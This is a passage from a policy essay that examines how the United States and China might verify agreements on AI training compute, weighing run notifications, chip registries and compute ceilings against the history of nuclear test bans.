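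The next exchange was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover the alert channel and the sharing of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

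Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned exchange took place in any other form.

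Neither account mentions verification either. In these public statements, the two governments have not offered inspections, an exchange of chip counts or notice of large training runs, let alone a ceiling. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions on chip sales.

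The incident channel is a weaker commitment than a reporting trigger because states would use it to send a warning after something has gone wrong. Under a reporting trigger, the other side would learn about a powerful model before or during its training. States also don't always send incident warnings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease outbreaks, which governments have failed to follow consistently during major emergencies.

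The United States and China could still build on their existing channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Using the channel to notify each other of very large training runs would require few new procedures.

### Is the obstacle technical or political?

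Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, give one of the more optimistic assessments. They rate how well states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
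| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A training ceiling would belong in the fourth row. The only substantive commitment reported from Shenzhen concerns military use, which belongs in the last row, so the two presidents have agreed on something that neither can easily check. The promise is easy to make because neither government has to show the other anything.

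The "yes" in the fourth row is more impressive because Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers can spread training over small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to regulate in detail.

Harack and colleagues' solution resembles Shavit's trusted cluster. The parties would build and guard a neutral data center together, and use it to check owners' data against hashes from chips with confidential computing or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think specialists could design, build and deploy some devices outside the chip in as little as several months, though the full network scheme needs more research. They also say that none of this will happen without political will.

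Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology than Baker and colleagues, but more hopeful that states will give inspectors access. They would use intrusive inspections in place of verification devices that are not ready. Baker and colleagues also think verification is possible, but they say it depends on unfinished research.

All three positions hold that success depends on governments wanting an agreement, and they differ mainly in what those governments should do while the technology is unfinished. The INF Treaty supports Scher and Thiergart's view that access can expand quickly once both sides want a deal.

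Sceptics can answer that states that want a deal still have a reason for secrecy. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses. Daley thinks AI makes this worse. Each extra check exposes more secrets, as does better analysis of the evidence, even though it improves detection. Limiting what inspectors may see leaves more doubt, and opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand still more checks.

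Both governments have something to hide. Bessent said in November that China's own chip technology was probably many years behind. If so, a full count would expose a weakness, like the one Khrushchev wanted to conceal. If China has more chips than Washington believes, a count would reveal that and might lead to tighter export controls. The United States would have to open more large data centers to inspectors, and it has a lead that it could lose.

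Even willing governments would have to worry about hidden sites. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence agencies to limit how much a state leaves undeclared, but whether that would be enough depends largely on how high the compute ceiling is.

The optimists' case also weakens over time, as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in five years, and a model that today takes 10,000 H100s running for a month to train would then take about 41. At Gundlach's much slower rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would take about 950. By the time states had spent five years learning to verify the work in large data centers, dangerous runs could fit into small ones.

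Governments can accept imperfect verification. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told Congress in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but still recommended the INF Treaty. He could tolerate a few hidden missiles because they would not have changed the military balance much. His argument will be less reassuring to a government that fears a single hidden training run.

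### Four rules and the access each needs

Rivals could adopt several rules that fall between today's incident channel and a strict ban. The table orders them by how much each side would have to show the other.

| Rule | What each side opens to the other | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of large runs | Figures on paper | Any run a government conceals |
| Shared chip registry | Sales records, chip counts and locations | What registered chips compute, and older chips left off the registry |
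| High ceiling at very large sites | Workloads and logs at those sites | Long runs at hidden sites of tens of thousands of chips |
| Low ceiling | Workloads almost everywhere, and searches for undeclared chips | Small hidden sites |

Notification needs the least access, because each government could collect figures from its own companies and pass them on without admitting foreign officials. Harack and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which an international body checks whether each country's own rules meet a common standard, as in civil aviation.

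The United States would currently struggle to promise China even a complete list of its large training runs, because no federal rule requires developers to report them. Congress would probably need to pass a reporting law first.

Daley describes a stronger reporting rule, in which the parties must declare every run above a threshold and any undeclared run is illegal. This might appeal to two countries that both expect to keep developing AI and fear being surprised. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations with records of chip use and chip inventories, and could ask for access when the two did not match. But verifiers would also have to look for undeclared runs, so this rule needs much of the same verification as a ban.

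A shared registry requires more openness but doesn't reveal what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues put tracking AI chips and chip-making equipment first among the steps states could take together. Much of the American stock is already publicly known, because Epoch AI has traced most of the world's compute to its owners.

The main obstacle to a registry is that American export controls give Chinese owners a reason to hide smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's central estimate, these chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. Registering them honestly would show Washington which smuggling operations had succeeded, so China would probably demand a promise that the United States would not use the registry to enforce export controls. An American government would find that promise hard to make, but without it the registry would start out missing a large share of China's AI compute.

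A high ceiling is the first of these rules that would let a rival see what a data center was doing. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator would need about 79,000 H100s, which would draw very roughly 80 to 120 MW. Sites that large are visible and few enough for inspectors to know them all. The two sides could keep inspectors out of everything smaller, including most university clusters and many military ones.

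A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would soon restrict companies. The largest training run on record in mid-2026 used half that much compute, and at the growth rate of recent years, the largest runs would double in size in five or six months. A government that agreed to this ceiling would therefore give up larger runs that its companies could otherwise soon carry out.

A few hundred chips are enough to break a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so to enforce a ceiling this low, verifiers would have to check small clusters and be able to search places that a government says contain no AI chips. Those searches resemble the visits Khrushchev refused, and there would have to be far more of them. Neither government has publicly indicated that it is ready for such searches. Both might accept them if they came to believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that one successful violation could be fatal for everyone.

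Rivals could plausibly agree on notification within months and on a registry within a year or two, if Washington were willing to set aside some of its export enforcement. A high ceiling seems possible once monitoring of large sites has worked for a while and both sides want to stop the next generation of models. On present evidence, neither side could credibly promise to keep to a low ceiling, because the other would have no good way to check.

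### Does reporting prepare for a ban or delay it?

The argument for starting with reports is that governments would learn how to verify compliance while the stakes were low. They would agree on how to count FLOP, set up offices to communicate with each other, and discover which records companies can falsify. A chip registry would be even more useful, because each year of delay leaves more unrecorded chips for inspectors to find later.

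Nuclear history offers some support. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but doubts about verification kept the treaty unratified for years, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably violated it. According to The Moscow Times (2018), the two sides agreed in 1987 to break the impasse with a joint experiment in which American monitors took measurements on site. The experiment resolved the dispute after argument had failed to. An equivalent for AI might be a joint test in which each side hides a training run in a data center that the other is allowed to monitor.

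The 1963 treaty supports the opposite view. It ended most fallout, and Kimball and Boese conclude that this reduced public pressure for a full ban. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising an extensive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Testing continued underground for three more decades. Negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

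Something similar could happen with compute. A government that passed a reporting law could tell worried voters it had dealt with the problem. Companies could accept disclosure in return for freedom to train, and the draft House bill already pairs federal disclosure duties with limits on what US states may do.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty probably did not prevent a full ban on nuclear testing in 1963, because Khrushchev had just refused every inspection and the realistic alternative was no treaty. It is more plausible that the treaty delayed a full ban in the decades afterwards, when fear of fallout no longer drove people to demand one. Neither Washington nor Beijing is offering a cap on training compute today, so a reporting agreement would not displace one now, but it could make one harder to win later.

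False assurance is a separate danger. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China is running a secret project. China would file a complete-looking declaration whether or not the project existed, so receiving one should leave the estimate at 10%. A search that would find a real project 20% of the time, and finds nothing, lowers it only a little:

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

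If the search would find a real project 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimated chance that one exists to about 1%. Reports give reassurance about a hidden project only if somebody also looks for one. Officials would be wrong to treat years of orderly reports as evidence that they don't need to look.

Starting with reports seems better than waiting for a ban that nobody has offered, provided the first agreement includes a chip registry. Paper notifications alone would get the parties used to contact but give them very little ability to check compliance with a ceiling. The parties could also reduce the risk of delay by setting a date to reconsider a ban, perhaps two or three years later, when a registry of new chips would probably cover most of the world's computing power.
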